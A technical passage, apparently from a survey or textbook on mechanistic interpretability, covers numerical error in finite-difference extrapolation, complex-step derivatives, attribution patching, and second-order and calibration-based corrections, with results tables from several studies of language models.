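Extrapolation subtracts estimates from one another with weights larger than 1, which amplifies any noise in them. To see by how much, suppose the metric in each run has independent noise with standard deviation s. In terms of individual runs, the forward combination is

2D₊(h/2) − D₊(h) = [4f(h/2) − 3f(0) − f(h)] / h

Its variance is (16 + 9 + 1) s²/h², or 26 s²/h². The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

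| Estimate | Variance (units of s²/h²) | Standard error (units of s/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, step h | 2 | 1.4 |
| Forward, step h/2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Forward, combined | 26 | 5.1 |
| Central, step h | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Central, step h/2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Central, combined | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The forward combination has 13 times the variance of the forward difference at step h, and the central combination has about 7 times the variance of the central difference at step h. Much of that increase comes from the smaller step. Relative to the half-step estimates, the variance is 3.3 times as large for the forward combination and 1.8 times as large for the central one.

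Extrapolation makes an estimate worse when the noise it adds outweighs the truncation error it removes. For central differences, it improves on the half-step estimate only if that estimate's truncation error is more than about 0.9 times its standard error. For forward differences, the truncation error must be more than 1.5 times the standard error.

Suppose the metric in the running example has a noise level of 0.0001, similar to the BF16 noise floor that Sweeney used. The central difference at h = 0.05 then has a truncation error of 0.0010 and a standard error of 0.0014. Combining this estimate with the one at h = 0.1 raises the typical error from 0.0018 to 0.0019. If the noise is only 0.00002, the same combination cuts the typical error from 0.0011 to 0.0004.

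At the higher noise level, the solution is to use larger steps. Combining the estimates at step sizes 0.2 and 0.1 gives a typical error of 0.0010. Using the same four runs for two repeats of the best single step gives 0.0014. Extrapolation can therefore help with noisy metrics, mainly because it makes larger steps usable.

If a researcher averages the metric over a random set of prompts and draws a new set for each step size, the extrapolation weights also amplify the sampling differences between the sets.

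### Shared randomness and paired perturbations

The weights on the runs always add up to zero, as in 4 − 3 − 1 for the forward combination, so any error that shifts every run by the same amount cancels. It helps to make the errors as similar as possible by using the same prompts, random seed, batch shape and GPU kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) in every run.

Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. If the noise in two runs has standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.99 makes the variance 100 times smaller than for independent runs.

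With a fixed seed, all the runs lie on one response curve. If that curve is smooth, extrapolation works as though there were no noise. The slope still varies from seed to seed, but the extrapolation weights don't magnify this variation. Fixing the seed suits experiments that add random noise to a prompt, because the researcher can reuse the same noise at every step size. It is less reliable for generated text, which can differ between runs. It also leaves some rounding error, since each shifted activation rounds differently even in identical kernels.

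Hu and colleagues use one simple form of this matching in their experiments. They compare every edited run with a replayed run that has no edit, and afterward they check that the editing code is no longer active.

Hu and colleagues also move the component by the same distance in both directions, as in a central difference. But they divide the gap between the two responses by 2 instead of 2h, so their score is a response to a shift of a stated size rather than a slope. On a second set of questions, no group of planned edits passed their numerical checks, partly because some differences were too small to reproduce accurately in BF16. They report the comparison as unavailable instead of recording an effect of zero.

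Pairing positive and negative shifts can hide an asymmetric response. In the running example, a shift of 0.5 raises the metric by 0.381, while a shift of −0.5 lowers it by only 0.101. The central difference combines these into a single slope of 0.482. The sum f(h) + f(−h) − 2f(0) measures the asymmetry, and the only extra run it needs is the unchanged one.

### The complex-step derivative

The complex-step derivative avoids the subtraction that causes cancellation. It shifts the component by an imaginary amount, ih:

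f(ih) = f(0) + ih f′(0) − (h²/2) f″(0) − i(h³/6) f‴(0) + …

The original value f(0) is real, and the slope appears only in the imaginary part. Dividing the imaginary part by h gives

Im f(ih) / h = f′(0) − (h²/6) f‴(0) + …

The truncation error is the same size as that of a central difference, but the step can be as small as the researcher likes. In the running example, a step of 0.1 gives 0.4158, and a step of 0.001 gives an error of only 0.0000004. A step of 10⁻¹⁰ works even in FP32, where an ordinary finite difference would return zero.

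Shen, Shao and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on a simple function in *Second-order Neural Network Training Using Complex-step Directional Derivative*. The errors of forward and central differences followed the usual V-shaped curve, while the complex-step error fell to about machine epsilon and stayed there. Shen and colleagues then used the complex-step method to get second-derivative information for training, by giving the weights an imaginary shift and reading the imaginary part of the gradient. They report that this was 14% faster than automatic differentiation in TensorFlow and 27% faster than in PyTorch.

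The method works only if every operation between the component and the metric extends smoothly to complex numbers. Addition, multiplication and exponentials do. Other parts of a transformer need care:

- **Normalization and attention.** Complex libraries often compute lengths and dot products by flipping the sign of one imaginary part, which destroys the derivative. The code must multiply the plain values instead.
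- **Softmax.** Most implementations first subtract the largest input for numerical stability. Complex numbers have no natural order, so the code must choose the largest real part.
- **ReLU.** This function also compares its input with zero, so it needs a similar rule, and no rule can give it a derivative at the kink itself.

Fast attention kernels may not accept complex inputs. The complex step estimates the same slope as automatic differentiation, so in interpretability it is probably most useful as an independent check on a small model in FP32.

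### When extrapolation helps in machine learning

Extrapolation can also improve methods other than derivative estimation if their error depends on an adjustable setting, such as the number of training steps. *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning* (Bach, 2020) examines when this works. Its basic condition is that the error approaches a fixed vector multiplied by a known power of the setting. A guarantee that the error shrinks at a certain rate is not enough, because the error could keep changing direction.

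Optimization algorithms illustrate the difference:

- **Averaged gradient descent** returns the average of all the points it has visited. After k steps, its error is a fixed vector divided by k, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially. Doubling the result after k steps and subtracting the result after k/2 steps cancels the main error. The outcome is simply the average of the later half of the points.
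- **Accelerated gradient descent** oscillates around the solution. Its errors at k/2 and k steps don't share a direction, so extrapolation gains nothing.
- **The Frank–Wolfe algorithm**, which handles constrained problems, benefits with one common schedule of step sizes but not with another. With the second schedule, the error already shrinks as fast as the extrapolated version of the first.
- **The Sinkhorn algorithm**, which finds efficient ways to move one distribution onto another, has an error that shrinks exponentially with its setting. The error series has no power term for extrapolation to cancel.

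Extrapolating from finite differences also requires a component's truncation error to approach a fixed multiple of h as h shrinks. The ratio check tests whether it does. Knowing only that the error is smaller than some constant times h does not justify extrapolation.

Bach also notes that a failed extrapolation does limited damage to a converging algorithm. The new error is at most the error after k/2 iterations plus twice the error after k iterations, so the main risk is wasting half of the iterations. This is less reassuring for finite differences, because the estimate from the smaller step size gets the larger weight, and rounding can make it the less accurate of the two.

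Bach's multi-step version cancels more error terms by combining results at settings of λ, 2λ, 3λ and so on. The weights are 2 and −1 for one cancellation, 3, −3 and 1 for two, and 4, −6, 4 and −1 for three. If the results have equal and independent noise, the variance grows by factors of 5, 19 and 69. Bach warns that the constants in the remaining error can also become very large. In his experiments on smoothing a function with sharp corners, three cancellations were enough to get most of the benefit.

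### An error estimate that fell to chance

The gap between the results at two step sizes can also serve as a warning sign, without any extrapolation. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) tests this on networks that predict the future state of a physical system. These networks replace slow numerical solvers, so users need to know when to distrust them.

Their own warning signal compares a single prediction over the full time span with two chained predictions over half the span each. A large gap between the two results means at least one is poor. For comparison, they computed a Richardson error estimate by running the conventional solver at its standard step and at half that step. They tested both on a gas flow that forms shocks, which are abrupt jumps in pressure and density.

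They scored each signal by how well it separated cases with large network errors from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At the shortest span, 2 time steps, the Richardson estimate scored about 0.88 and the network's self-comparison 0.86. From 4 to 64 time steps, the Richardson estimate scored between 0.38 and 0.53, while the self-comparison stayed between 0.81 and 0.97. The Richardson estimate also took up to 31 minutes for 50 trajectories, while the self-comparison took under a second.

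Lakshmanan and Chopra explain that the network's errors concentrate at shocks, where the leading truncation term is no longer informative. The test also puts the Richardson estimate at a disadvantage, because the estimate measures the conventional solver's truncation error and they scored it against the neural network's error. The result therefore shows that the solver's truncation error is a poor guide to the network's error, but it does not show that Richardson extrapolation fails to estimate the solver's own error. The comparison covers only one of their three physical systems, and only conditions similar to the training data.

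Their self-comparison also worked poorly when the network's errors no longer depended on the length of the prediction step. For a bouncing ball under unfamiliar physical conditions, the errors at one time span came from miscounted wall collisions, and the self-comparison's score fell to 0.44.

### Patches at several doses

The order check requires response measurements at several fractions of a patch. Hu and colleagues published suitable data from Qwen3-32B. They took 187 reworded versions of multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong, although it had answered the original versions correctly. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the activation at the last token of the reworded question toward its value on the original question. They recorded the average rise in the correct answer's margin, which is its logit minus that of a competing wrong answer.

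| Fraction of the patch | Average rise in margin | Rise divided by fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.114 | 4.456 |
| 0.5 | 2.270 | 4.540 |
| 0.75 | 3.48 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 4.793 | 4.793 |

The forward differences in the last column fall by 0.253 when the patch fraction drops from 1 to 0.5, and by 0.084 when it drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The ratio of these changes is 3.0, but a first-order method should give 2. The simplest explanation is that two error terms matter at these large steps. Fitting both to the fractions 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gives contributions at the full patch of 0.17 from the linear term and 0.23 from the quadratic term. The fit predicts a rise of 3.49 at 0.75, close to the measured 3.48.

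One round of extrapolation from the two smallest fractions gives a slope of 4.37, and a second round gives 4.40. The slope is therefore probably about 8% below the full patching effect, so the average response to this late patch is nearly linear. Responses in individual cases may still be strongly curved.

The ratio is uncertain. If the logits lie between 16 and 32, BF16 rounding alone could plausibly shift the gap of 0.084 by about 0.02. The published averages also have no uncertainty ranges, so we can't tell from them how much the ratio would vary with a different set of questions.

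Noise can make the check useless, as in a second experiment by Hu and colleagues. They measured how a patch changed the log-probability of a target answer, using 93 pieces of recorded reasoning from 25 questions. The forward differences were 0.00703 at the full patch, 0.00823 at half and 0.00848 at a quarter, which gives a ratio of 5.0. But the 95% interval for the effect of the full patch is 0.0014 to 0.0129, far wider than the gaps between the estimates. The experiment also included a patch of −0.5, which allows one central difference, but checking the order of the central method would also require patches of −0.25 and −1.

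A limited search found no study that applies Richardson extrapolation to component scores in language models. Extrapolation may have attracted little interest because a backward pass already gives f′(0) for every component without a step size. Related work addresses a different problem, which is that even an exact slope can poorly predict the patching effect. Zhang and Wang add curvature information to the scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) introduces a method that measures some patching effects exactly and uses the errors it finds to adjust the other estimates.

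## Using one gradient to predict the effect of a patch

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component without running the network with that replacement. Nanda (2023) proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to search a large model for components worth testing by actually replacing them. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

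### The algorithm

To predict the effect of patching clean activations into a corrupted run:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save all activations and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from that metric and save its gradient with respect to every activation. (Training uses gradients with respect to the weights instead.)
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one to get the patch direction δ. Multiply δ entry by entry with the gradient and add up the products.

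The sum is ∇M(a) · δ, which equals f′(0). If a component has three entries, with δ = (0.5, −1, 0) and a gradient of (0.4, −0.1, 3), its score is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. The last entry has the largest gradient but contributes nothing, because it has the same value in both runs. Swapping the two prompts gives the prediction for patching in the other direction.

One backward pass is enough because backpropagation computes the metric's derivative with respect to every intermediate value as it works back through the network. The gradient at an early component includes that component's influence on the metric through all the later layers.

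The same pass can also score connections between components, such as the effect of one attention head's output on the input of a later head. Syed and colleagues call this edge attribution patching. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so the metric's gradient with respect to each term is the same as its gradient with respect to the sum. One gradient per receiving component can therefore be used to score every connection into it.

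An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position. Measured patching effects don't generally add up this way, because the effect of patching two heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### The cost compared with exact patching

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

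Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch so exhaustively. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions at once, which takes 1,200 runs, and then patch only the important heads at each position separately. Even the first stage takes 300 times as much compute as attribution patching.

The measured speedup from attribution patching is smaller but still large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, includes timings for single MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. Attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds per layer. Exact patching of every neuron took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, even though the software processed many patches in one batch.

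### Extending the tangent line to the full patch

Attribution patching assumes that the response to an infinitesimal shift continues at the same rate up to t = 1. In the running example, its prediction of 0.420 falls 45% short of the measured 0.762. The calculation gives no sign of this error because it uses only the gradient at t = 0.

The slope at another point can give a better estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken halfway along the patch gave estimates close to the measured effect. For mirrored sets of inputs, it derives that the error at the starting point is, to leading order, −2 times the error at the midpoint. In the running example, the midpoint slope is 1.000, which is 31% too high, and the ratio of the two errors is −1.4 rather than −2 because the curve bends too strongly for the leading term to dominate. Using midpoint gradients also loses the method's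 main advantage, because the network has to run with each component halfway through its own patch, so every component needs its own forward and backward pass.

### Where Nanda expected it to fail

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the model should answer "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit difference between the two names.

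Predictions were close to the measured effects for attention head outputs, the heads' internal parts and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

Layer normalization causes much of the error for the residual stream, because it rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has two entries and changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the metric is the second entry minus the first after rescaling to length 1. The metric rises from −1 to 1, an effect of 2. The gradient at (1, 0) accounts for the growth of the second entry but not for the loss of the first, because reducing the first entry at that point only shortens the vector, and rescaling undoes that. The predicted effect is therefore 1. Nanda had expected estimates for patches near the final layer to be almost exact, since little computation remains there, but normalization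 made those inaccurate too. It causes much less error for single heads, because each usually contributes only a small part of the stream.

His explanation for the first MLP layer is that in GPT-2 Small it works largely as an extension of the embedding, the table that assigns a vector to each token. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point between two of their vectors may not represent anything meaningful.

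Nanda also listed where he expected the method to do badly on other tasks, and described the list as speculation with limited evidence behind it:

- circuits that depend on a few important MLP layers;
- early parts of circuits in which many layers build on one another;
- attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1 and change a lot;
- large patches, such as a whole residual stream.

He expected better results near the end of a circuit, for attention heads that mainly move information, and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight rising from 0.3 to 0.7.

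Patching and its gradient estimate both miss some effects. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs both A and B, patching A alone into a corrupted run has no effect, and the gradient correctly predicts zero. Finding the interaction requires patching A and B together or choosing a different pair of prompts.

Because of these weaknesses, Nanda suggests using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, for instance by running exact patching on the components with the largest scores. Missing an important component then matters much more than including an unimportant one, because exact patching later rules out the unimportant ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also propose attribution patching as a filter before exact patching, and describe two ways it misses important components.

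### An early test on connections between components

In 2023 Syed and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects for the connections in their small model of Python documentation. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27, so the predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

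The slope is weaker evidence of a general overestimate than it looks. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the predicted and measured effects must have had almost the same standard deviation. Most of the slope's shortfall below 1 therefore comes from scatter rather than from predictions that are uniformly twice the measured effects.

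A few connections had badly inflated scores, and the most extreme was the one with the concave response curve. Syed and colleagues found the same curve shape in the other outliers they examined, all of which started at the model's embeddings. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the network, which fits Nanda's worry about embeddings.

Despite these errors, the method was good at recovering circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks for which other researchers had identified a circuit by hand. They ranked the connections by the absolute value of their scores and checked how many of those above each possible cutoff belonged to the known circuit. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the tasks. On the third, a slower method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time using exact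 patching, did better with one of its two metrics.

Recovering a circuit only requires separating its connections from the rest. On the IOI task, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Overestimating the effect of a connection in the circuit does no harm in such a test. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits are also imperfect, so very precise scores could not have improved the results of the comparison. In the documentation model, they got better results by first removing low-scoring connections with attribution patching and then running ACDC on the rest.

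Attribution patching cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the metric with which ACDC won. This divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. It is zero without a patch and can't be negative, so every response curve starts at its minimum, where the slope is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero.

### Accurate rankings with inaccurate magnitudes

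Scores with large errors can still rank components correctly. If every score is too low by the same factor, the order doesn't change. If each score is wrong by at most e, any two components whose true effects differ by more than 2e stay in the right order. Rankings go wrong when components of similar importance have differently shaped response curves. For example, a component with a straight response curve and an effect of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5. It would rank above a component with the running example's curve, which has an effect of 0.762 but a score of only 0.420.

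Zhang and Wang measured both kinds of accuracy, using Kendall's τ for rankings. τ is the share of component pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M, a small open model, to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on completing factual statements. If there were no ties, attribution patching ordered between 68% and 86% of the pairs correctly.

To measure errors in magnitude, they averaged the errors on the five components with the largest measured effects and divided by the range of measured effects. This error was 52% on the Gemma task where τ was 0.72, so the estimated sizes of the most important effects were badly wrong even where the overall ranking was the best they report.

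A ranking can also be accurate overall but misplace an important head. On the IOI task, attribution patching found 95% of the top 20 heads in GPT-2. But the head with the seventh-largest measured effect ranked only 27th because its score was 4.4 times too small, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have dropped it. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Sometimes even the ranking is wrong. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements. The metric was the model's error in predicting a demonstrated movement.

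| Model | Correlation of sizes | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For π0.5, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Instructions with reversed directions caused some of the worst errors. In four layers, attribution patching predicted a tiny positive effect where the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.25 but hardly changed the correlation of sizes. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the two models differ in many ways and both ran in their released mix of number formats. It does show that good agreement on one model doesn't make the method trustworthy on another.

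### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

If the errors follow a pattern, a few exact patches can reveal it, and the researcher can then adjust the scores of unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang call their version Guided-AP. They define a component's residual as its measured patching effect minus its attribution score, so adding the residual to the score gives the measured effect.

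They illustrate the patterns with GPT-2:

- Four components carried 80% of the total error on the test prompts.
- Residuals on a single prompt leaned toward one sign, so the scores were mostly too low or mostly too high.
- Components with large residuals on one set of prompts tended to have similar residuals on another set.

**Within one prompt,** Guided-AP uses the shared sign. For each MLP layer, it allows 256 exact measurements:

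1. Compute attribution scores for all neurons and sort them into eight equal groups by absolute score.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group. This is the pilot sample.
3. Take the median of the 64 residuals.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest absolute scores.
5. Add the median to the score of every neuron that still has no exact measurement.

The few very large residuals have little effect on the median. For example, if five residuals are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, their total absolute error is 1.02. Shifting the scores by the median, 0.03, reduces the total to 0.89, while shifting them by the mean, 0.204, increases it to 1.39. On identical pilot samples, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

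The natural alternative is to use all the running time for verification, by patching only the components with the largest scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang use this as their main baseline, with the same running time as Guided-AP. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's mean absolute error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

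The pilot sample has to represent the neurons that remain unmeasured. As a check, Zhang, Zheng and Wang also used the median residual of the verified neurons, which have unusually large scores, to shift the rest. The table gives the errors on Gemma relative to verification alone, with 256 measurements in each case.

| Task | Verification only | Shift from verified neurons | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
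| IOI | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Across all three models, the shift from verified neurons raised the error in eight of nine cases.

The errors that Guided-AP reduces on Gemma were already small. In a comparison on 30 prompts per task, the absolute errors of plain attribution patching totaled 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effect. This is far below Zhang and Wang's 52%, probably because a single neuron is a much smaller patch than an attention head and because their figure covers only the five most important components.

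These errors are small enough that rounding also affects the results. Zhang, Zheng and Wang ran the models in FP32 and later recomputed the final readout of the reference measurements in FP64. Against the new reference, the improvement on Gemma fell from 17% to 10% on IOI and from 26% to 23% on factual completion, possibly because every effect is measured by subtracting the same unpatched metric. A rounding error in that metric shifts all the residuals equally, so the pilot median includes that shift. Recomputing the pilot measurements in FP64 as well restored most of the lost improvement.

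The correction does little for rankings. Verification alone found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma. Adding the same number to many scores also doesn't change their order, unless the researcher ranks by absolute value and some scores are close to zero. The correction can't help much when the residuals have no common sign, either. On Gemma, at least three quarters of the residuals shared a sign in only about half of the prompt–layer combinations.

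Many studies report a component's average effect over a dataset. Averaging doesn't remove an error that has the same sign on most prompts. With Guided-AP, a researcher can estimate that error on a small calibration set and add it to the average score.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang tried this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each task, then analyzed 100 new prompts without patching any of them. On factual completion, the error in the estimated average effects fell by 75% for one model and 79% for the other. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had any exact measurements, and the others kept their uncorrected averages. Averaging the exact measurements to estimate each head's effect gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the attribution scores.

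The same procedure raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average residual and is less than twice as large. If the true residual is 0.10, for example, a correction of 0.25 increases the error to 0.15. Biased calibration data can easily produce such a correction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the heads with the largest scores on each calibration prompt, so a head's data came mostly from prompts on which its score was unusually large, and its residual on those prompts may not be typical. On subject–verb agreement, they found no reliable improvement for either model.

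Calibration data can also help decide which heads to verify on each new prompt, which requires knowing the typical size of a head's error but not its sign. If a head's error is large but changes sign, its average residual is near zero, so only exact measurement will help, not a fixed correction. With 16 verified heads per prompt and the calibration work spread over a projected 10,000 prompts, learned selection lowered the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on IOI but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, compared with verifying the heads with the largest scores.

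Calibration also takes time that a short study may not recover. Where the correction of averages worked, Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that it recovers the time spent on calibration after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same amount of time to patch the highest-scoring heads exactly gave a lower error than calibration did in every setting.

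## Adding curvature: second-order and multi-step corrections

A few exact patches can correct attribution scores when the errors of many components follow a common pattern. Second derivatives can correct scores without any exact patches. They measure how sharply each component's response curve bends at the starting point, and the researcher can adjust that component's score accordingly.

### The second-order term

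The slope of the response curve is f′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. Differentiating again gives f″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian at the shifted activation. Adding the second-order term of Taylor's formula to the attribution score gives

f(1) − f(0) ≈ f′(0) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is now the Hessian at the unshifted activation. In the running example, the corrected estimate is 0.420 + 0.640 = 1.060. The measured effect is 0.762, so the correction turns an estimate that was 45% too low into one that is 39% too high. The curve steepens at the start, and the quadratic approximation keeps steepening after the real curve has begun to level off. Adding the third-derivative term raises the estimate to 1.474, which is even worse.

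The error that remains after the correction is

∫₀¹ (1 − t) [f″(t) − f″(0)] dt

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ times the distance moved, the bracket is at most L₃ t ‖δ‖³. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives the earlier bound of L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving the patch length divides this bound by eight but the second-order term by only four, so the correction works best for short patches.

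Zhang and Wang's estimated bound held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2, and most of the exceptions came from the first layer. The median estimate of L₃ was 0.065 there, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last. Patches in early layers pass through more of the network, so the curvature can change more. Gemma showed no clear trend with depth.

### Two backward passes

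For an activation with 768 entries, the Hessian has about 590,000 entries. The correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which software can compute without forming the matrix:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient g = ∇M(a), and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Compute the single number g · δ, treating δ as a constant.
3. Run a backward pass from that number. Its gradient with respect to a is Hδ.
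4. Multiply Hδ entry by entry with δ, add up the products and halve the sum.

Take M(a) = a₁a₂² at a = (1, 1), with δ = (1, 1). The gradient is g = (a₂², 2a₁a₂), so g · δ = a₂² + 2a₁a₂, which equals 3 at this point. Differentiating g · δ with respect to a gives Hδ = (2a₂, 2a₂ + 2a₁) = (2, 4). The second-order correction is ½ δ · Hδ = ½(2 + 4) = 3. The corrected estimate is therefore 3 + 3 = 6, and the actual effect is 8 − 1 = 7.

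In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and the HVP correction took 2.2 seconds. They kept gradients in FP32. Some efficient attention routines do not support the second backward pass, so a researcher may have to switch to a slower one.

The correction also allows the Kullback–Leibler divergence to be used as the metric. Attribution patching gives only zeros for this metric because the gradient is zero at its minimum. The curvature there is usually positive, so ½ δᵀHδ still gives an estimate when the patch δ is small.

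### Several shorter steps

If one quadratic step overshoots, the researcher can divide the patch into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and HVP at the start of each. With aₖ = a + (k/K)δ, the estimate is

Σ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / 2K² ], summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

Each step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), and the total error over K steps is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). This bound needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one-step bound, because L₃ must limit how much the Hessian changes between any two points on the path, not only from its value at the start.

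| Steps K | Estimate in the running example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.060 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.004 |

Going from 5 steps to 10 cuts the error by a factor of four, as expected from the 1/K² rule. Going from 1 step to 2 cuts it by less than a factor of three because the steps are still too long for the rule to apply.

The extra steps require more compute because only the first step starts from the shared, unpatched run. Later steps, such as midpoint gradients, need separate forward and backward passes for each component.

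### Results for typical components

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on seven language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. They used three tasks: IOI, factual completion, and "greater-than", in which the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names, and the prompts for the other two tasks by replacing a token near the start with a random one. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

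The table gives median relative errors for Pythia-410M.

| Component | Attribution patching | With one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Results for other models were similar. The correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. For whole MLP layers in Qwen, the median error fell from 45.6% to 15.7%.

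In Pythia, replacing a neuron's value before its activation function has exactly the same effect as replacing the resulting value after it, so a researcher can score neurons at either point. As the two rows for neurons show, attribution patching is far more accurate after the function, because there it does not approximate the function by a straight line. Its median error there is about 4% with a single gradient, compared with 12% for the HVP correction before the function.

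This comparison also weakens one of Zhang and Wang's main conclusions, that most of the error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the component. That conclusion must hold for attention heads and the residual stream, because the curvature can only arise later in the network. But for neurons scored before the activation function, most of the error seems to come from the activation function itself.

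Their evidence for the general claim is a comparison of two second derivatives for neurons. One is φ″(z), the curvature of the activation function φ at the neuron's input z, and the other is the curvature of the metric with respect to z. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on φ″(z) alone had an error of more than 750%.

However, φ″(z) is not the neuron's full local contribution. If G is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

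M″(z) = G″ φ′(z)² + G′ φ″(z)

The local contribution is G′ φ″(z), and the gradient G′ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Leaving out G′ could destroy the correlation even if the activation function caused all of the curvature. The test does show that φ″(z) alone is useless as a correction.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The correction also works on features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and Wang used autoencoders with 24,576 features on the residual stream at two layers of GPT-2 Small. On 50 IOI prompts, they scored roughly 2,500 features per layer, including all those with a measured effect above 10⁻⁸.

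| Layer | Mean error, attribution patching | Mean error, corrected | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 0.9999 → 1.0000 |
| 9 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 0.9996 → 1.0000 |

The correction removed 81% to 86% of an already small error. Changing one feature usually moves the residual stream only slightly, so a straight line already fits well. Because the correlations were at least 0.9996, the correction would probably change few conclusions about which features matter on this task. The result covers one small model and one task.

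### Results for the most important heads

Median errors describe typical components, most of which hardly affect the output. Errors are much larger for the five heads with the largest measured effects. The table gives these heads' average error as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column is for integrated gradients (IG), which in this test averages ten gradients along each head's patch.

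| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
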